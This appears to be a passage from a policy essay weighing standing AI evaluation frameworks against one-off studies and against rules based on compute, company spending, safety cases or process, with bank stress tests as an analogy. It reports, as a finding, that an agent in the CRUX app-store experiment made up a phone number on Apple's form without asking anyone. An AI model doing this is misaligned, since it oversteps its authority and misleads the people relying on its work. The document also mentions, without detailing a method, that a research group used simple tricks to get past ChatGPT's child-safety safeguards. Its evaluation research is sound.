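The second argument is that policymakers need results they can compare across models and years. RAND's team runs many benchmarks on many models for this reason, according to Wei, whereas a typical machine-learning paper compares only a few models. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, propose an EU body to make such comparisons more reliable. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) They want evaluations to have four qualities:

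- **Internal validity:** the result is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method.
- **External validity:** the result is a good guide to what the model does elsewhere.
- **Reproducibility:** the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.
- **Portability:** other organisations can run the test on their own equipment.

Researchers have found flaws in many evaluations. One well-known science benchmark gave noisy results over ten runs of the same test. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but not what it would do after someone had removed its safeguards through further training, which is cheap. Portability, meaning that different evaluators can run the same evaluation and get consistent results, matters in the EU because the AI Act allows developers, the AI Office and independent experts working for the Office to run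 evaluations.

The proposed taskforce would consist of independent researchers and sit within one of the advisory bodies that the Act created. It would update the standards about once a year, or sooner if someone raised a credible alert. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit evaluations before and after release, including the AI Office's own. Paskov and colleagues want the standards to keep changing because they think rigid standards could do harm in such a young field.

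The third argument is legal certainty. A developer that knows the trigger and the consequence can prepare its safeguards, budget for a delay and contest a mistake. If a regulator restricts a model because of a new study, the developer can fairly ask whether a competitor would have received the same treatment. Certainty also helps regulators, because a decision made under a published rule is easier to defend in court.

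The fourth argument is that a standing framework leaves developers less room to choose convenient tests. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* describes companies that test a model on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then make sweeping claims about its ability to reason. Those claims increasingly influence regulators. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of benchmarking practice, lists misaligned incentives and gaming among the systemic flaws it finds. Freedom to choose the test can also make a dangerous model look safe, because a safety score depends partly on the answer format. If the framework sets the answer format, elicitation method and number of runs before the model exists, nobody can choose them based on the results they produce.

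### How bank stress tests became law

Banking regulators have tried something similar. A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would still have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The first US exercise covered the 19 largest banks during the financial crisis. It ran from late February to early May 2009, according to *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Bernanke, 2009), by the Federal Reserve's chairman at the time.

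Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury in 2009 and later became a Fed governor, calls that year's bank stress test an ad hoc measure. Barr (2025) writes in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that ten of the banks had to raise a total of $75 billion, and that nine found private investors within six months. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that the ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity by November.

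This single exercise already had a consequence. The government had also committed emergency funds to the banking system, and Barr thinks this backstop was a large part of the test's success. Later changes made the test regular and altered its consequences.

| Period | When the test ran | What followed from a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Once, during the crisis | The bank had to raise capital |
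| 2011 to 2019 | Every year | The Fed could restrict payments to shareholders |
| 2020 to 2025 | Every year | A formula raised the bank's capital requirement |
| 2026 | As usual | No change, because the Fed had frozen the requirements |
| From 2028 | Every year | The formula will use the average of the last two results |

Large banks' common equity rose from roughly 5% of their risk-weighted assets to 12% or more after the crisis. Barr says stress testing contributed directly, though other new capital rules also played a part. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Cook (2026), another Fed governor, credits the annual tests with letting supervisors raise weaknesses with banks well before the problems became serious.

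The Fed runs its own models on data from the banks, so a bank cannot choose a method that makes it look stronger. Unemployment in the test's hypothetical recession must also peak at 10% or higher, which keeps the test from becoming too easy when the economy is strong.

Critics have attacked the tests from opposite directions. Banks complained that the process was opaque and unpredictable, and in December 2024 their trade associations sued the Fed, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios for comment. The Fed then proposed to do so. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Governor Waller (2025) supported the change, saying it would improve accountability and build confidence that the process was fair.

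Barr opposed full disclosure, comparing it to handing out the exam questions in advance. Banks had already found ways to game the tests without it. In the late 2010s, some bought cheap short-term protection against a recession much like the one in the test, which reduced their projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, that protection would have become too expensive to maintain.

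Barr also expects a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object to whatever raises their requirements and keep quiet about risks the models underestimate. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) calculated that changes to three of the models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a change to a fourth model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

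In February 2026, the Fed froze the capital requirements until 2027. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the delay would let it correct any deficiencies in its models after public feedback (RegReport, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). Barr dissented because the requirements would reflect outdated risks (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026). The banks did very well in that year's test, but their requirements stayed the same (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026).

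The Fed adopted the disclosure and averaging rules in September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr voted against. 鲍 (Bao) reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the Fed expects the rules to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Bao also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, who calls the stress test an increasingly hollow exercise and would stop using it to set those requirements.

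The US had tied a stress test to capital once before, for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the government had to rescue in 2008. Frame, Gerardi and Willen call that test "a spectacular failure" in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. The regulator never updated its model of mortgage performance while the rule was in force, and it assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

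### Objections and replies

An advance commitment covers only the dangers that somebody thought to test for and then detected. *Making safety commitments conditional on risks is nice* makes this objection to company safety frameworks, and adds that evaluations can currently show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. A pass could therefore make people overconfident. Supporters can reply that triggers should set a minimum, so that a bad result obliges the regulator to act but a good one does not stop it from acting on other evidence. This reply does not help if the regulator suspends its own rule, as the Fed's board did in 2026.

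Results are easiest to compare over time when the test stays the same, but the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test shows the risk of never changing a test. AI changes faster than mortgages do, and Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, observes that evaluations are changing more rapidly than the frameworks for using them. One answer is to run the old and new versions on the same models until evaluators know how the scores relate. The Fed used to phase in important changes to its own models over two years. Manheim also argues that even a bad evaluation gives some information if its users understand what it measures.

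*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that replacing worn-out tests is not enough, because this treats each failure as a local technical fault when the whole system is producing the failures. It cites a US government study that found monitoring after release was underdeveloped compared with testing before it. A framework triggered only at release would add to that imbalance, which is a reason to include later triggers like those in the EU Code.

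Legal certainty is the hardest of the four to defend, because the banks used it to weaken the test. Once results determined how much capital a bank needed, the banks had a reason to game the test and a legal argument for seeing how it worked. Supporters can say that a developer needs to know the procedure and the consequence but not the test questions. But the banks sued even though the Fed had followed roughly that policy, publishing its general methods while withholding the full models.

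Barr proposes separating the test from the capital requirement. General rules would set capital requirements, and the Fed could change its tests freely and impose an individual requirement on a bank in exceptional cases. He accepts that requirements would then fit each bank less closely. An AI regulator could similarly use a confidential test to decide which models to investigate, and base any restriction on the investigation's findings. The test would be harder to game, but developers would know less about how they would be treated, and the regulator would commit itself to less.

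A standard transfers the choice of tests from developers, who may pick convenient ones, to whoever writes the standard. If the writer chooses badly, every evaluation has the same blind spot, and developers will press for lenient tests just as banks do. Barr warns of a "model monoculture" in which banks concentrate on the Fed's models and neglect their own risk management. Paskov and colleagues concede that standards could create a false sense of security and that the extra work could discourage new evaluators.

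Even so, outsiders can more easily criticise one public choice that applies to every developer than a private choice made by each developer. The standard test also need not be the only one. After 2022, the Fed ran additional scenarios that did not affect capital requirements, including high inflation in a stagnant economy and the failure of large firms outside banking. Paskov and colleagues suggest open competitions to find new risks and better evaluation methods, and rewards for people who discover vulnerabilities.

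## The case for many varied one-off evaluations

The Fed used extra scenarios to look for weaknesses that its main test did not cover. Supporters of one-off evaluations want this kind of exploration to play a much larger part in AI policy, with many independent groups choosing their own questions. Few would abolish standing tests, but they worry that lawmakers who commit to a fixed list of tests now will choose the wrong ones, and that nobody will test for anything else.

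### Hazards that nobody listed

A fixed test can detect only the problems its designers thought to look for, and rerunning it on the next model does not check for new ones. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on symptoms and on how soon to see a doctor. The company already had a health benchmark, HealthBench, which includes emergencies. Less than seven weeks after the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published an outside test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

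The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They then varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance in 16 ways, which gave 960 responses. They compared these with the level of urgency that three doctors had assigned to each case.

They thought the most important failure might be in a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. In one case, a patient described such thoughts and a possible method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also gave normal blood results. Ten of the 14 written cases about suicidal thoughts never produced the banner. A test that scored only the chatbot's written advice would have missed these failures.

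A different result, which drew wide attention, was that in 52% of responses to emergencies the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. That figure represents 33 of 64 responses to four written cases about two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned an asthma attack. The chatbot made no such error in 128 further responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, and including them lowers the share to 17%. The study is therefore good evidence that the chatbot can make this dangerous error, but poor evidence of how often it does.

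Exploring can also reveal abilities. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRUX, a project that gives agents long, messy tasks in the real world. In its first experiment, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. Many coding benchmarks test only programming, but this task also included publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and waiting for a review.

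The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took $25 of that, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of its login details. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing, since agents might soon be able to flood the store with apps. They also found in their logs that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form without asking anyone, which a pass-or-fail score would have missed because the submission succeeded.

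A single run gives little evidence of reliability, as Kapoor and colleagues accept. But a successful run shows that the task is possible, which may be what matters if someone can keep trying. An agent that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50. Benchmarks can miss such an ability because an agent may fail for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA. In a one-off study, a person can solve the CAPTCHA and let the agent carry on.

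Other outside groups have checked whether companies keep their promises. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a non-profit, tested ChatGPT with simulated child users. It judged 41% of the responses harmful, and 82% when it used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a child appeared to be in crisis, but ChatGPT almost never did.

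The article does not give the number of prompts or explain how the centre decided what was harmful, so the percentages are hard to interpret. The missing notifications are stronger evidence, because checking whether a notification arrived takes less judgement than deciding whether a response was harmful. A month earlier, Common Sense Media had separately found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

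### A young science

The second argument is that the science is too young for lawmakers to choose particular tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, the US government's standards agency, NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

Weidinger and colleagues argue that sciences advance by revising both their instruments and their idea of what they are measuring. Early thermometers gave conflicting readings, which showed scientists that they needed a more reliable liquid. Later attempts to calibrate thermometers taught them more about temperature. If a law had required everyone to use the same early thermometer, nobody would have seen the conflicting readings that led to a better one.

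AI evaluators often want to measure things that are only vaguely defined. To study misinformation, for example, they can check a model's answers for accuracy, but they need experiments with people to learn whether anyone believes the false answers, and a study of the wider system to learn how those answers spread. Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it. Many risks still have no valid test that a law could require.

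However, they argue that ad hoc approaches "rarely scale" and that evaluation needs permanent institutions and shared tools. One of their examples is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, which helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid vaccination. This led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. A standing system can therefore find unforeseen harms if it collects whatever people report, rather than answers to a fixed list of questions.

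### Evaluators who correct one another

Different evaluators also notice different things, so ten varied tests catch far more than ten copies of one test. Evaluators can also find faults in each other's methods. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) appeared a month after the ChatGPT Health study and challenged its exam-style format. The chatbot had to choose a letter from A to D and, unlike a doctor, could not ask a clarifying question. Ramaswamy and colleagues had acknowledged that an open conversation might produce more qualified advice. If a regulator had written their test into a rule, correcting the test would have meant amending the rule.

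Evaluators correct one another only if their methods really differ. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) covered many more products than the other study. In all 23 cases it found where a chatbot underrated an emergency, the chatbot reported high confidence. But it also used four levels from A to D, so if forcing a chatbot to choose a letter distorts its advice, both studies may share the problem.

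The main drawback of varied evaluations is that their results are hard to compare. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. The internet also changes, so the same task may be easier a year later. These faults are serious in a test that decides which models a company may sell, but they matter less in a search for hazards, because evaluators can turn a discovery into a repeatable test afterwards.

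Evaluators can also make their methods more consistent while leaving the tasks open. The CRUX researchers found that almost every published open-world evaluation lacked at least one basic element: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or costs reported alongside results. They now treat all four as working rules. Epoch AI, a research group, welcomed CRUX as a step towards making such work more regular and rigorous.

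Selective publication is harder to fix. An evaluator who finds nothing alarming may not write it up, and in many open-world evaluations the only account comes from the people who ran the experiment. Some researchers do publish undramatic results. Ramaswamy and colleagues fixed eight hypotheses in advance and reported all of them, although they found a significant effect for only one. Reassurance from family or friends changed the chatbot's advice in borderline cases. Fixing hypotheses in advance and releasing logs help readers judge a published study, but don't reveal unpublished ones. To learn about those, readers would need a public register of the tests evaluators had started.

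### Standards, checklists and TEVV-Athlon

Whoever designs an official test decides which harms count. In most fields, experts and interested groups first agree on a standard, and evaluators then check whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that in AI the evaluations come first and take the place of the standard. Companies describe their own tests in the language of standards, which suggests expert agreement and public deliberation that never took place.

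This gives the companies authority well outside their expertise. OpenAI, for example, describes itself as a leader in safety and cites its work on child protection, bias and elections. Those subjects involve political and moral choices, but when a technical test replaces those choices, the people who built it look like the experts. Specialists in consumer protection, civil rights and privacy lose influence, and so do the usual political processes.

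Abdu and Jacobs also show how the argument that AI testing is a young science can help companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI testing was in its infancy compared with the testing of planes and cars, and asked for more funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs interpret this as an argument for delaying regulation and keeping technical experts, many of them in industry, at the centre of it. They do not think that variety solves the problem, because a company can pick the tests that suit it. They want specialists and the public to agree on standards before anyone designs the evaluations.

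A fixed list of evaluations can also become a box-ticking exercise. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) writes that during his career in technology risk he has seen organisations become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He says that finishing the process becomes almost as important as learning from it. TechNet (2025), an industry group, asked NIST to move red-teaming and other adversarial testing from an appendix of an earlier draft into the main text, arguing that they uncover risks that standard tests do not.

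In August 2026, NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which is meant to guide evaluators without prescribing tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes "a four-stage method for developing customized assessments", in which an organisation puts its AI system through "events" and "tools" that produce data on the concepts it wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests".

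A hospital that was thinking of buying a triage chatbot might use the four stages, which Marks lists, as follows:

| Stage | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | State what it needs to know, such as whether the chatbot recognises emergencies |
| Define and construct | Choose written cases and plan a supervised trial with patients |
| Apply and measure | Run both and record the results |
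| Synthesize and interrogate | Decide what the results support and what remains uncertain |

According to Marks, the draft also recommends combining several methods and warns that a system tuned to a benchmark may do worse in real use. He expects auditors and executives to press for a standard version anyway.

TEVV-Athlon fixes a procedure but leaves out the other parts of a standing framework, including when an organisation must test and what must follow from a bad result. The organisation also sets its own objectives. That suits the hospital, which wants to know whether the chatbot is safe, but a company selling the chatbot could choose objectives it expected to meet.

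### Access and legal protection

None of this work is possible if the developer can forbid it. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe a start-up that offered a law school a licence for its new AI product. The terms prohibited any "test or review" of the product. The school, which had experts in AI governance and a standing committee on AI, got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suspect that the clause may have been standard wording, in which case customers with less legal expertise may have signed it without noticing.

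White House guidance requires US federal agencies to monitor and evaluate the AI they use, and to make sure that their contracts allow this. A ban on testing a high-stakes system would conflict with those requirements. No similar guidance protects private customers or independent researchers.

Kapoor and colleagues want developers to give outside evaluators access before release and a legal safe harbour for testing products in good faith. ChatGPT Health had reached millions of users by the time Ramaswamy and colleagues published, and earlier access might have let OpenAI repair the crisis banner before anyone relied on it. Researchers need the safe harbour because testing for dangerous behaviour often means asking for things that the terms of service forbid, so without it a careful researcher risks losing access or facing legal action.

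Outside evaluators also need money and expert time. Setting up the CRUX experiment took about eight hours of work and two trial runs, and the compiler project described earlier cost about $20,000. The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even automated analysis of these logs may miss something important.

Giving researchers access does not oblige anyone to act on what they find. Some findings are used in lawsuits. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had endangered children and misled parents, and the Center for Countering Digital Harm says its earlier research is helping the state's case. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and many findings will never lead to one. Ramaswamy and colleagues end their one-off study by suggesting that health chatbots may need a standing framework for safety evaluation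 before they go on sale, as medical devices do. A milder rule could require developers to publish a reply to credible outside findings within a set time, while leaving researchers free to choose what to test.

### Governing the tests themselves

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco take a position between the two camps. They would keep permanent oversight and extend it to the tests themselves, because they expect every AI metric to lose its value as developers and models adapt. They illustrate the danger of poorly checked tests with the Hubble Space Telescope, which sent back blurred pictures after its launch in 1990. Engineers had checked the shape of its mirror beforehand, but their measuring instrument was wrongly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check.

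Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures that constrain one another, since a single score can rise with accuracy even as fairness falls. They want evaluators with different incentives, and regular independent reviews of whether each metric still tracks the risk it was meant to. Warning signs would include a sudden jump in scores across many models, or benchmark gains with no matching improvement in real use. They would also give every major evaluation framework a sunset clause, so that a benchmark lapses unless someone shows it is still valid.

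A dedicated body, whose main job would be to evaluate evaluations, would carry out these reviews. One-off studies could supply much of its evidence. For instance, the body would need to see the criticism of the ChatGPT Health study's format before a regulator adopted a similar test.

Gasser and colleagues admit that no existing institution can work this way, and they leave other scholars to decide what form one should take. Sunset clauses also create the risk that a benchmark lapses before its replacement is ready. The rule that depended on it would then have no trigger, and developers who disliked the rule would have a reason to delay the replacement. A regulator could avoid this by keeping the old test in force until it had approved a new one, but it might then spend months enforcing a test it no longer trusted.

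## The case for basing rules on something other than test results

Some writers would base legal duties on the computing power used in training, the size of the developer, a written argument for safety, or good procedure, rather than on test results. Few of them want to stop testing, but they doubt that a score from either a standing framework or a one-off study can support a rule by itself.

Barnett and Thiergart show that a developer citing evaluations as evidence that its present model is safe relies on three assumptions in addition to the test results. It needs seven more to show that future models will be safe too.

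| Model | Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Perhaps for human misuse, but much harder for AI acting on its own |
| Present | A model that fails the test tasks cannot do the dangerous task | Perhaps for misuse, but unclear for AI acting on its own |
| Present | Evaluators have brought out the model's full ability | Perhaps for misuse, but unclear for AI acting on its own |
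| Future | Evaluators have considered every route open to the next models | Not yet for misuse, and not feasible for AI acting on its own |
| Future | The test tasks are a good measure of precursor abilities | As for the present model |
| Future | The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursor | Not at present |
| Future | Evaluators have brought out the full precursor ability | As for the present model |
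| Future | The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough to stop in | Not at present |
| Future | Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Future | Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | Not yet, because nobody has a track record |

Barnett and Thiergart would run evaluations even where these assumptions fail, because the results are still useful. They object to citing a good result as proof of safety.

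### Compute thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how to work out training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. An Nvidia A100, for example, can perform 312 trillion calculations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that speed, about 5,300 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations in ten weeks.

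Developers can also estimate the total from the model's design. For a standard language model, it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would need about 9 × 10^24 calculations, just under the EU's threshold.

Developers decide both numbers before training starts because they have to budget for chips. A regulator can therefore learn the figure before there is a model to test, and can impose duties that must begin early, such as protecting the model from theft during training. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies can verify the figure without seeing the model's design or data.

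*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the idea furthest by proposing compute thresholds at which development would have to pause. It rejects evaluations as the primary threshold because they cannot cover every risk. Such a rule does not depend on assumptions about test tasks or elicitation, because it uses neither. But it relies heavily on forecasting, since the regulator has to predict what a model will be able to do from compute alone.

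Predicting risk from compute relies on several imperfect correlations. According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), loss with ability, and ability with risk. If each of those correlations were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

More efficient training further weakens the connection between compute and ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 calculations today would take 10^25 after about two years at the slow rate, or seven months at the fast one. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually a developer might need only a small cluster of chips that nobody monitors.

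Heavy computation at the time of use is a separate problem for thresholds based on training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that soon after the veto of SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, OpenAI released o1, which does better on many tasks when it has more time to think before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training calculations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many times.

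Even counting a model's training compute has become harder. Fine-tuning and other training after the main run once used about 1% of the total, but Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates of 10% to 20% by 2025. They also ask whether developers should count failed runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, whereas the EU's AI Act suggests including fine-tuning and artificial data, so the same model could be above one law's threshold and below another's.

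*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a better measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute at the time of use. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute of a larger one would get the same score if it used a hundred times as much per answer. However, a regulator can't know how much compute people will use for answers until they use the model, so this measure gives up early warning.

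In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss itself, which accounts for more efficient training. Developers would agree on limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought this "directionally much better than just compute". In response to the proposal, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figures. But Kaplan warns that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss could therefore push developers to do more reinforcement learning. Loss is also close to a test result, because developers measure it on the model.

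Choosing a compute threshold also depends on tests, because a regulator can hardly know how much compute is dangerous without testing models trained with different amounts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that allowing officials to update a threshold doesn't settle how experts would choose the new one.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large AI developers and treat each one's activities as a whole. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the models, so legislators would need to revise the trigger less often.

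The duties could range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, but favour some form of transparency. A developer might have to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous propensities it had found, and on how it had looked for them. It would also report major decisions made in between. Nobody would need to decide whether an update created a new model, so a developer could not avoid reporting by releasing many small updates.

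A spending trigger also gives developers less reason to avoid testing. If a law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, a developer would have a reason not to look for them. Under the spending trigger, the law applies whatever the developer finds. A developer that looks less hard would still have less to report, but it would have to disclose its testing methods, and a regulator could question weak ones.

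Some dangers also lie outside any single model. A spy might steal a company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A capable agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens could become dangerous when combined with a weaker model that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failed internal procedure can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory usually can't become riskier because of what the manufacturer does next.

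The US executive branch is considering a related plan. According to Lawfare, every frontier developer would be subject to a self-regulatory organisation whose rules had the force of law, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation or that it would regulate too heavily.

Developers might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing their budgets among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labour law, and that it would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading companies. They admit they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to developers well behind the frontier, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

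Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as evidence that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model. They also warn that rules based on ordinary measures of company size would cover large firms that are only trying out AI. Counting only spending on AI development would exclude those firms, but it can still miss a small company with a risky model.

Company-based rules on security or staff vetting do not depend on any of Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions. But a developer's report that it has found no dangerous abilities is only as reliable as its tests, so it still depends on the three assumptions about present models.

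### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it later spread to other industries, including carmaking and healthcare. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has drafted examples.

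A law based on this approach would set a goal and require the developer to persuade a reviewer that it had met that goal. The developer would choose the evidence. In the hospital example, the developer's main claim might be that releasing the model will not make serious attacks appreciably more likely. Supporting claims might be that the model can't break into a well-defended network, that vetting keeps criminals out, and that the company would notice misuse in time to stop it. The 40 practice break-ins mainly test the first of these supporting claims. A model that solved 17 of them might be acceptable with strong vetting, while one that solved 10 might not be if anyone could download it and remove its safeguards.

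The law therefore avoids a fixed list of tests and a single passing score. It still depends on Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions, though it can make them explicit. A developer can rely less on those assumptions by relying more on its safeguards, but it then has to show that the safeguards work.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and firing birds at an engine is only one step in showing that. AI safety cases tend to start once the model is finished and rest on testers having found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system is retired.

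This is good advice, but it may be harder to follow for AI. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers don't build in each ability deliberately, and often learn what a model can do only by testing it. A developer can record why it removed pathogen data from training, but it still has to test whether the model learned the dangerous material some other way. Safety arguments will probably rely more on tests for AI than they do for aircraft.

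Safety engineers also warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence, and that asking them to make a case for safety harms their reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a safety case properly involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. Either way, the reviewer would need enough expertise and independence to reject a polished argument.

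### Process and disclosure

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish rules about what developers may do with their AI from rules about how they do it. They compare this to food law, where banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Although weak evidence of harm may be a reason to delay a ban, they argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

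One proposal sets out 15 goals for policymakers. Developers would have to register frontier models, assess the risks themselves and have a third party assess them too, document their security and shutdown procedures, monitor how people use their models, and report serious incidents. Governments would set up AI institutes and protect whistleblowers. The duties would apply whether test results were good or bad.

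Casper and colleagues think that companies will avoid creating evidence against themselves unless they have a duty to document risks. Lawyers commonly warn businesses that an engineer's email about a dangerous design could help an opponent in a lawsuit. If developers had to document risks, and courts could compare each developer's records with those of its competitors, careless work would become a legal risk.

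They also warn against treating a good record as proof of safety. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before the 1986 disaster. At 95% confidence, nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

Mistakes also do less harm under process rules. If a compute threshold makes a company register a harmless model, the company does some unnecessary paperwork, which Casper and colleagues consider negligible beside the risks. They would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before using such a threshold to restrict a model. Their argument works better for registration than for independent risk assessments, which can be expensive. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to assess risks, but that is little help to a smaller company that crosses the threshold later.

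A duty to follow a process relies on none of Barnett and Thiergart's ten assumptions, because it doesn't depend on whether the model is safe. For the same reason, a developer could document a dangerous model thoroughly and then release it. Someone has to read the assessments and decide whether to intervene, and that decision will often depend on test results. Casper and colleagues accept that disclosure may lead to stricter rules, and say this would happen because the information had persuaded policymakers.

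### A cheap filter before an expensive test

Compute and company size are stand-ins for risk, so rules based on them will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging such criteria by how early they become known, how easy they are to measure, and whether outsiders can check them.

| Measure | When a regulator can know it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
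| Training compute | Before training | Efficient models and heavy computation at the time of use |
| Company's AI spending | From its budget or accounts | Capable models from small developers |
| Result of a capability test | Once there is a model to test | Abilities that evaluators did not look for or bring out |
| Number of users | After release | Dangerous models with few users |

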